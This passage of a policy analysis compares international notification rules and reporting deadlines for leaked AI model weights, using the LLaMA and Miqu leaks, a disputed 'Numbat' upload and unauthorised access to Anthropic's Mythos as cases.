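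A government must inform other countries "which appear to it to be concerned", so it decides which ones those are. This wording doesn't identify any particular country when the files are on a torrent that anyone can join. It would work better soon after a secret theft, when investigators might know where the thief lived or which foreign server had received the files. The government could then warn only one or two countries.

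It is harder to say whether France should have told the United States about the Miqu leak on the grounds that Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2. Meta had already published Llama 2, so its use as the base model gave the United States little reason for concern by itself.

A better reason for France to contact the United States was that an American company, Hugging Face, was hosting the files. Hugging Face could have removed them, and its records might have helped identify miqudev. The customer may also have been American, though its location isn't public. If Meta had instead licensed an unpublished model to Mistral, the base model would have mattered a great deal, because the leak would have revealed most of an American company's secret.

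The duty in Article 5 also applies to countries other than the one where the material disappeared. If American officials had been the first to recognise Miqu on Hugging Face, the same wording could have required them to tell France. That would be useful for AI leaks, because the company, the leaker and the website are often in different countries.

The convention also leaves governments considerable freedom to withhold details. They act "in accordance with their national law" and do not have to share information that would endanger their security. A country that receives information in confidence needs the sender's consent before passing it on.

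### The four health questions

The *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) of the World Health Organization (WHO) give countries exact deadlines for reporting to WHO and four questions for deciding what to report. They took effect in June 2007 and bind almost every country. The amended version in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) uses the same deadlines and questions, but it applied to most countries only from September 2025, after both leaks.

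Each country must be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. If the assessment shows that an event may be an international emergency, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing it, which allows 72 hours in total. But the 48-hour limit is in an annex on the abilities every health system must have, not in the article on notification. WHO (2023) published proposals from India, the United States and New Zealand to add the limit to that article, counted from when a country's national contact office receives the relevant information. The text adopted in 2024 doesn't include this change.

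Governments must always notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza. For other events, officials answer four questions and must notify WHO if at least two answers are yes. The table adapts the questions to leaks and lists the answers an official could reasonably have given that week.

| Health question | Adapted to a leak | LLaMA, week of 3 March 2023 | Miqu, week of 28 January 2024 |
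|---|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Could the leak seriously harm the public? | Contestable | Probably no |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Is the leak unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Contestable |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Is there a significant risk that copies will spread abroad? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict the model or its developer's products? | Probably no | Probably no |

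**Serious harm.** Under WHO's guidance, potential harm counts even when there are few or no cases yet. To argue that the LLaMA leak was serious, an official could have cited Meta's paper, which called the largest model competitive with the best from Google and DeepMind. Another official could have tried the model with Meta's sample code and concluded, as many early users did, that it performed poorly. Miqu performed well, but people who wanted a capable model for fraud could already download Mixtral.

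Under the guidance, an event is also serious if a country needs outside help to control it. France would have needed American help to get Miqu removed from Hugging Face, so on a literal reading the leak was serious just because the host was foreign. This reading is too broad, since the criterion is meant for countries that lack staff, money or medicines.

**Unusual or unexpected.** The answer is yes if an event is either unusual or unexpected. The senators later argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread, but a public leak of a large company's new language model was still unusual in March 2023.

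Whether the Miqu leak counts as unusual depends on the day an official assessed it. The guidance treats an event as unusual if its cause or source is unknown. On 30 January nobody outside Mistral and its customers could be sure what the model was or who had made it, so an official could easily have judged the event unusual. The next day Mensch explained that a customer's employee had leaked an old model, and an official could then have decided that this was an ordinary breach of trust. Both days would have fallen within the 48 hours allowed for assessment.

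**International spread.** Both answers are clearly yes, because anyone with an internet connection could download the files.

**Restrictions by other countries.** Neither leak seemed likely to lead to an import ban. Under the health guidance, however, requests for information from foreign officials or international media are enough to answer yes on this criterion. Reporters were questioning Meta within days, so an official who applied the guidance literally could have answered yes for LLaMA. This test makes little sense for AI, because reporters ask about many events that would not lead any government to impose restrictions.

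The United States would therefore probably have had to give notice of the LLaMA leak, while France could have defended either decision on Miqu. The result for LLaMA does not depend on whether the model was dangerous, because novelty and spread are enough to require notice. The answer on spread will be yes for any leak posted on a public website, so only one other yes is needed. An AI version of the test could prevent notices about trivial leaks by also requiring a yes on serious harm.

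An agreement between governments could also copy the rule for smallpox and list models whose theft governments must always report. Officials would then not have to argue about how much harm a very capable stolen model might do. LLaMA would probably not have been on such a list, since Meta had announced it only a week before the leak.

All notices under the health rules go to WHO, which avoids the problem of choosing which countries to notify. WHO normally can't make a country's notice generally available to other countries until certain conditions are met. One is evidence that efforts to stop international spread will probably fail because of the nature of the disease or its carrier. The equivalent condition for leaked weights would nearly always be met, because nobody can recall the copies.

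### Adding the company's deadline to the government's

A government can pass on only what it knows. The nuclear accident convention accepts this by asking for information "as then available" to the notifying country. If Meta had no duty to tell the US government about LLaMA, a treaty would have required the government to report an event that it might know only from the news. If a company does have such a duty, the government may hear nothing until the company's own deadline has almost passed. The longest delay between a leak and a notice to other governments is therefore:

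company's delay in noticing + company's deadline + government's assessment + government's notice

Suppose Meta had first learned of the LLaMA leak on 6 March and reported on the last day that the EU's Code of Practice allows. With the health rules' two periods for the government, the total would have been:

3 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 11 days

Other governments would have heard by 14 March. The table repeats the calculation for the other company deadlines, assuming the models were in scope and the leaks were reportable. In the first row, the government learns of the leak on the same day as the company.

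| Company's deadline | LLaMA, from posting | LLaMA, from acknowledgement | Miqu, from posting | Miqu, from acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, government learns the same day | 6 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 | 31 January 2024 | 3 February 2024 |
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 9 March 2023 | 12 March 2023 | 3 February 2024 | 6 February 2024 |
| 5 days (EU Code of Practice) | 11 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | 5 February 2024 | 8 February 2024 |
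| 7 days (US federal bill) | 13 March 2023 | 16 March 2023 | 7 February 2024 | 10 February 2024 |
| 15 days (California) | 21 March 2023 | 24 March 2023 | 15 February 2024 | 18 February 2024 |

Even these dates leave out some steps. A report to California would first have to reach the federal government, and that step has no fixed deadline. Arnold and Llerena warn that information is of little use if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. An international agency would also need time to pass the notice on. WHO must do this "as soon as possible" once it is free to share the notice.

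Shortening only the government's deadline would save little time, because the company's deadline is usually longer. Under California's rule, cutting the government's 72 hours to 24 would save two days out of 18. The two periods could overlap if companies had to send a brief first notice immediately, or if the government began its assessment when it saw the leak in the news.

If a theft is secret, the time the company takes to notice it could be longer than all the other periods combined, and no deadline for governments could shorten that delay.

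### Unofficial reports and requests for verification

The health rules also let WHO consider reports from sources other than governments, which could include news articles and online posts. Before it acts on such a report, WHO must ask the country concerned to verify it. The country then has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply or acknowledgement and to provide whatever information is available about the event.

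This procedure suits leaks that first appear on public forums. If an AI agency had seen the 4chan post about LLaMA on 3 March 2023 and asked the United States about it that day, the United States would have had to reply by 4 March, two days before Meta is known to have acted. For Miqu, the agency could have asked France on 30 January 2024, when users published comparisons with Mistral Medium, and received a first reply by 31 January.

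The first replies would probably have contained very little information. American officials could have acknowledged the request, but they would have had to ask Meta whether the files were genuine, and Meta refused to answer that question when The Verge asked. Verification would therefore work much better if national law required the company to answer the government.

Verification would also help to filter out hoaxes. Anyone can upload a file and claim it came from a famous company, and for three days people had several plausible theories about Miqu's origin. If every government investigated every rumour separately, most of the work would be wasted. One agency could instead ask the government best placed to get an answer from the company.

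Countries can also start the process by reporting risks outside their territory. Under the health rules, a country should, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours of getting evidence of certain risks abroad, such as an infected traveller or contaminated goods. Under a similar rule for AI, a government could report a torrent of another country's model without waiting for that country to admit the leak.

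A country can still delay its answer. WHO asked China on 1 January 2020 about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, later identified as COVID-19, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January, later than the rules allow. If a country refuses WHO's offer to help assess an event, WHO can share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough. The rules only permitted this when LLaMA and Miqu leaked, but the 2024 amendments say that WHO "should" do it. An AI agency would need a similar power, since a government might want to protect a national company from embarrassment.

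### Whether a notice advertises the files

The main objection to these notices is that more people learn what to look for. A message to nearly 200 governments will probably not stay secret, and some recipients might want the weights for themselves. China's military researchers had little difficulty adapting one of Meta's models, so an American warning that a better one had leaked could prompt them to download it.

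The objection has little force for LLaMA and Miqu because the files were already public, so an intelligence agency could have found them without a diplomatic message. If the United States had learned of the LLaMA leak on 6 March 2023, it would have had to give notice by 9 March. By then, Vice had reported the leak and people were sharing download scripts on GitHub. Miqu was on one of the best-known websites for AI models, and Mensch had discussed it publicly.

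Publicity might have mattered more in the first day or two, before the news had spread far beyond 4chan and a few specialists. A government could have reduced the risk by describing the model and saying what help it needed, without a download link. It could also have contacted only the countries whose companies were hosting copies and sent a general notice later.

The objection is much stronger when a thief has copied weights in secret. A notice could alert the thief to the investigation, or reveal to a rival government that someone may be willing to sell the weights. For such thefts, the physical protection convention is a better model than the health rules, because it lets a government choose which countries to tell and requires them to keep confidential information secret. But it would also let a government avoid telling a country that the thief was planning to attack.

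## A disputed upload and access without copying in 2026

LLaMA and Miqu were both genuine leaks of complete, usable models, but two incidents in 2026 were less straightforward. Around 1 November, an anonymous Hugging Face account offered files it described as an unreleased Anthropic model called Numbat, and nobody has publicly established whether they are real. In April, a small group reportedly used Anthropic's restricted model Mythos without permission, but there was no report that they took its weights. The EU's reporting duty and California's law were already in force on both dates, so at least some of the tests for these incidents are not hypothetical.

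### What the Numbat uploader claimed

The account burner22 claimed on the files' page, *numbat*, that they were a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model. The model supposedly had about 14 trillion weights, in 772 files totalling 7.72 terabytes. According to burner22, Anthropic's evaluation team had stored the weights at four bits each to test the model on fewer chips. The page did not include an explanation of how the files got out.

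Hugging Face displayed a size of 6.8 trillion weights, less than half the claimed figure. The storage format can explain the gap, so it doesn't prove that the upload was fake. FriendliAI (2026), a company that hosts models, describes how the format, NVFP4, packs two weights into each byte and adds a one-byte scale for every 16 weights. A website that counts each byte as one weight will therefore show far too few. For example, Hugging Face displays 397 billion weights for NVIDIA's four-bit version of DeepSeek-R1, although vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide to running the model, gives its size as 671 billion.

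If the 6.8 trillion are all bytes with two weights in them, Numbat has 13.6 trillion weights, and the files should take up:

(13.6 × 10^12 ÷ 2) + (13.6 × 10^12 ÷ 16) ≈ 7.65 × 10^12 bytes

That is within 1% of the claimed total. The match isn't perfect, because Hugging Face seems to have counted the scales in NVIDIA's model, and counting them in Numbat would have given about 7.7 trillion. But the mismatch does not show that Numbat is fake.

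A plausible size doesn't show that an upload is real either. The joke model *vacuum-16t* has 16.5 trillion weights, all of them zero. Its creator explains that Hugging Face reads the size from a short header at the start of each file, without checking the weights. Uploading the model's 8.25 terabytes required sending less than a megabyte, because the site transfers identical blocks of data only once. Another empty model, *leviathan 19t*, reached 19 trillion weights the same way.

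### The evidence for and against Numbat

burner22 gave three main reasons to believe the claim. One was the name. In March 2026 Anthropic had accidentally included a debugging file in an update of Claude Code, its programming tool, and so exposed the tool's source code (Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that this was the second such leak in just over a year). The code mentioned an unreleased model called Numbat. But *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported the name soon afterwards, so anyone could have known it by November.

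burner22 also argued that the design was what people would expect of Anthropic's next model. A hoaxer would choose such a design for exactly that reason. The remaining argument was that the numbers in the files were consistent with each other, for instance that each scale fitted the weights it applied to. This shows at most that somebody used the format correctly. Random numbers put through ordinary conversion software would pass the same checks.

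Some details count against the claim. NVFP4 is NVIDIA's format, but burner22 wrote that Anthropic's evaluators ran the files on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which would be odd but not impossible. The page also listed only the first of the 772 files by name, and people who wanted more were told to "be patient", so it is unclear whether a complete set was ever available. Hugging Face counted 5,846 downloads in a month, but very few can have been of the whole model, since that many full copies would total about 45,000 terabytes.

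The timing is ambiguous. Days earlier, Anthropic had confirmed that outside researchers from a group called Cathedral had found a way into its internal systems in under 12 hours. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said the researchers had reached some sales, personnel and IT data but no model weights. The news might have made any claim of a leak more believable, including a false one.

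Anthropic appears to have made no public statement about Numbat, and nobody seems to have published an independent test of the weights. The company publicly confirmed the Claude Code leak and Cathedral's access, so its silence is slight evidence that it saw nothing to confirm, though it could also be investigating. The origin of the files remains unproven, but nothing burner22 offered as proof required access to Anthropic's systems.

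### Numbat compared with Miqu's first three days

Miqu was in a similar position until Mensch's post on 31 January 2024. It was also a quantised model from an unknown account, the technical clues were suggestive, and the company had not yet commented.

| | Miqu, 28–30 January 2024 | Numbat, around 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader's claim about origin | None | An unreleased Anthropic model |
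| Main public clue | Answers very similar to Mistral Medium's | A codename that was already public |
| Hardware needed to hold the weights | Two consumer graphics cards for the smallest file | At least 97 A100s |
| Model to compare it with | Mistral Medium, through a website | None available to the public |

Outsiders could run Miqu at home and compare it with a model they could already use. Running Numbat would instead cost about $145 an hour at the 2023 rental price for A100s, after a very long download. The results would also be hard to interpret, because burner22 described a model that had not yet had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so it would lack the habits of phrasing that people used to identify Miqu.

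A real checkpoint of this size would be just as hard to run as a fake one, so being unable to test the model is not evidence that it is fake. But because very large models are so hard to test, the developer may be the only party that can determine whether one is real.

### How quickly a developer can check

A developer can check much faster than outsiders because it has the original. No company seems to have published how long this takes, so the times here are estimates.

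The quickest check is whether Anthropic ever trained a model with the design described in burner22's files, which has 114 layers and 1,224 experts. Someone on its training team could tell within minutes. Anthropic can also compare the digital fingerprints that Hugging Face shows for large files with those of its own files. A match would immediately show that the files are Anthropic's, but the fingerprints could differ even if the weights were the same, because splitting the files differently changes them.

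The developer would next compare the weights themselves, for which a sample is enough. One of Numbat's 772 files is about 10 gigabytes and takes 13 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second. The developer would find the same part of its own checkpoint, convert it to four bits and check whether the values match. Even if unrelated weights matched half the time by chance, the probability that 1,000 of them would all match is 1 in 2^1000, or roughly 1 in 10^301. The comparison might take a few hours, or a day or two if the engineers first had to work out which checkpoint to use.

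Confirming a leak is easier than ruling one out. One matching sample proves that at least some of the weights leaked, but a failed match might mean only that the engineers compared the wrong checkpoint or that the uploader altered the files. If the uploaded model's design also differs from the company's, the company can be fairly confident that the claim is false.

### What would count as a reasonable belief

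An anonymous claim alone should not be enough to create the reasonable belief that starts the federal bill's seven-day period. Otherwise, anyone with a free account and a few hundred kilobytes of data could start that period for any company.

Mistral had good reason to believe the Miqu leak was real almost as soon as someone there looked at the files, because they matched a model it had given customers. Outsiders found the same files weak evidence because they didn't know such a model existed.

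With Numbat, the answer depends on whether Anthropic was training a model with 114 layers and 1,224 experts, which only Anthropic knows. If it was, and had told nobody outside the company, a stranger would have been very unlikely to guess both numbers, so Anthropic would have had a reasonable belief within minutes, before comparing any weights. If it had no such model, it probably never had a reasonable belief.

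An authority therefore cannot tell from public information when the reporting period began. It would need to know who at the company saw the claim, what they checked and when. A rule could require developers to keep a dated record of such checks even when they decide not to report. It could also set a time limit for checking a specific public claim, since a company that avoids checking may never form a belief.

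The EU's Code of Practice requires less certainty, because its five-day reporting deadline runs from a reasonable suspicion. If Anthropic had suspected a leak on 1 November, its report would have been due on 6 November. Anthropic could have finished checking the files well before then. It might also have argued that the duty to report doesn't cover a model still in training. California's law would not have required a report even if the files were genuine, because nobody is known to have been hurt.

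### Provisional reports and their withdrawal

A provisional report would let a company warn an authority before it has finished checking the facts. This adds little under a five- or seven-day deadline, since the company can usually finish checking in that time. It would be more useful under a deadline of 24 or 72 hours, or when a company is slow to find the right checkpoint.

Early warning is easier to justify for a model of Numbat's size than for LLaMA or Miqu. At 100 megabits a second, 7.72 terabytes take just over seven days to download. If the files had been genuine and still uploading, a report on the first day might have reached the authority before many home users had a complete copy. The authority could then have asked Hugging Face to take the files offline during the check and to keep its records on the uploader. This would not have stopped everyone, because a data centre with a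 connection a hundred times faster could have finished in under two hours.

The main objection is that companies would report every hoax. Limiting provisional reports to claims that pass a quick check of the model's design would exclude empty models like *vacuum-16t* and probably most other fakes.

A company also needs a way to withdraw a report that turns out to be wrong. European data-protection law has a good precedent in the EDPB's guidance. An organisation that reports a personal data breach and later finds there was none can tell the authority, which records the incident accordingly, and there is no penalty for the mistaken report. The federal bill requires developers to supplement their reports but has no procedure for withdrawing one.

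Withdrawal shouldn't depend only on the company's word, though. A developer whose weights had leaked would have a reason to call the files fake, and if nobody else could test the model, the lie might go undetected. The company could state which files it compared with which checkpoint, and let the authority watch it repeat the comparison. A provisional report should also expire on a fixed date unless the company confirms, extends or withdraws it, so that unresolved rumours don't stay on file indefinitely.

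### Unauthorised use of Mythos

Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies so that they could improve their security before a wider release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), relying on reporting by Bloomberg, recounts that members of a private Discord group got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI.

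The group reportedly used Mythos regularly but not for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, it gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so its account is much better supported than burner22's. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", but it had found no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* also linked the activity to an outside development platform. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

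The route resembles Miqu's. In both cases the developer trusted another company whose staff it could not closely supervise, and somebody who worked there was apparently involved. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the approved companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also thought that China must already have got in. That is speculation, but a government would have less reason than a Discord group to show a reporter what it had done.

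People who downloaded Miqu had files they could run without Mistral, while the Discord group apparently had only access to a model running on computers that other people controlled. Each request had to go to those computers, which would answer only if they accepted the user's credentials. Cancelling the credentials or switching off the model ends that access.

A government can also force a cut-off of access. In June 2026 a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos, and the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Some early testers, including Cisco, kept theirs. No order could have achieved even this partial cut-off for the copies of LLaMA or Miqu.

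Someone still has to notice the access before anyone can end it. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that the Discord group could still use Mythos, about two weeks after first getting in. By contrast, Anthropic said that its monitoring had picked up some of Cathedral's activity before the researchers reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. That intrusion was into Anthropic's own systems, not a vendor's.

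Ending access also does not undo what people have already done with the model. Mozilla had used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and anyone who had used it to find others would still know about them. They could also train an imitation on its saved answers. The developer should at least have logs of what they asked, which it never has for a copied model.

### How the rules treat access and copying

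Most rules on weight leaks treat the two cases differently, because using a model is different from accessing its weights. The table doesn't cover whether the models were large enough for the rules to apply.

| Rule | Someone passes on a copy, as with Miqu | Someone uses a hosted model, as with Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probably covered, though "secure storage" is a doubtful fit | Not exfiltration, but possibly another serious cybersecurity breach |
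| California, New York and Illinois | Covered only if it causes death or injury | Outside the clause on weights; covered if a catastrophe follows |
| Federal bill of June 2026 | Probably covered | Not theft of weights, but arguably a near miss |
| SEC rule for public companies | A poor fit if the copy was on someone else's computer | A better fit, because it covers systems the company uses |

Only the EU's rules could realistically have required Anthropic to report the Mythos access at the time. The company has signed the Code, and the model was almost certainly above the compute threshold. If the access was a serious cybersecurity breach and Anthropic learned of it only on 21 April, the report was due by 26 April. But the Commission could not yet enforce the duty, and Anthropic could have argued that nothing serious had happened. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic reported the access.

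California's law was in force but did not apply, because nobody accessed the weights and no catastrophe followed. The SEC's rule did not apply because Anthropic was a private company.

The federal bill's near-miss clause might fit best. By Bloomberg's account, the group had access to a model with unusual hacking ability and chose not to attack anyone with it. As the clause requires, harm was therefore avoided because of the users' restraint and not because of Anthropic's safeguards. An authority could reasonably want to hear about the incident while the group still had access.
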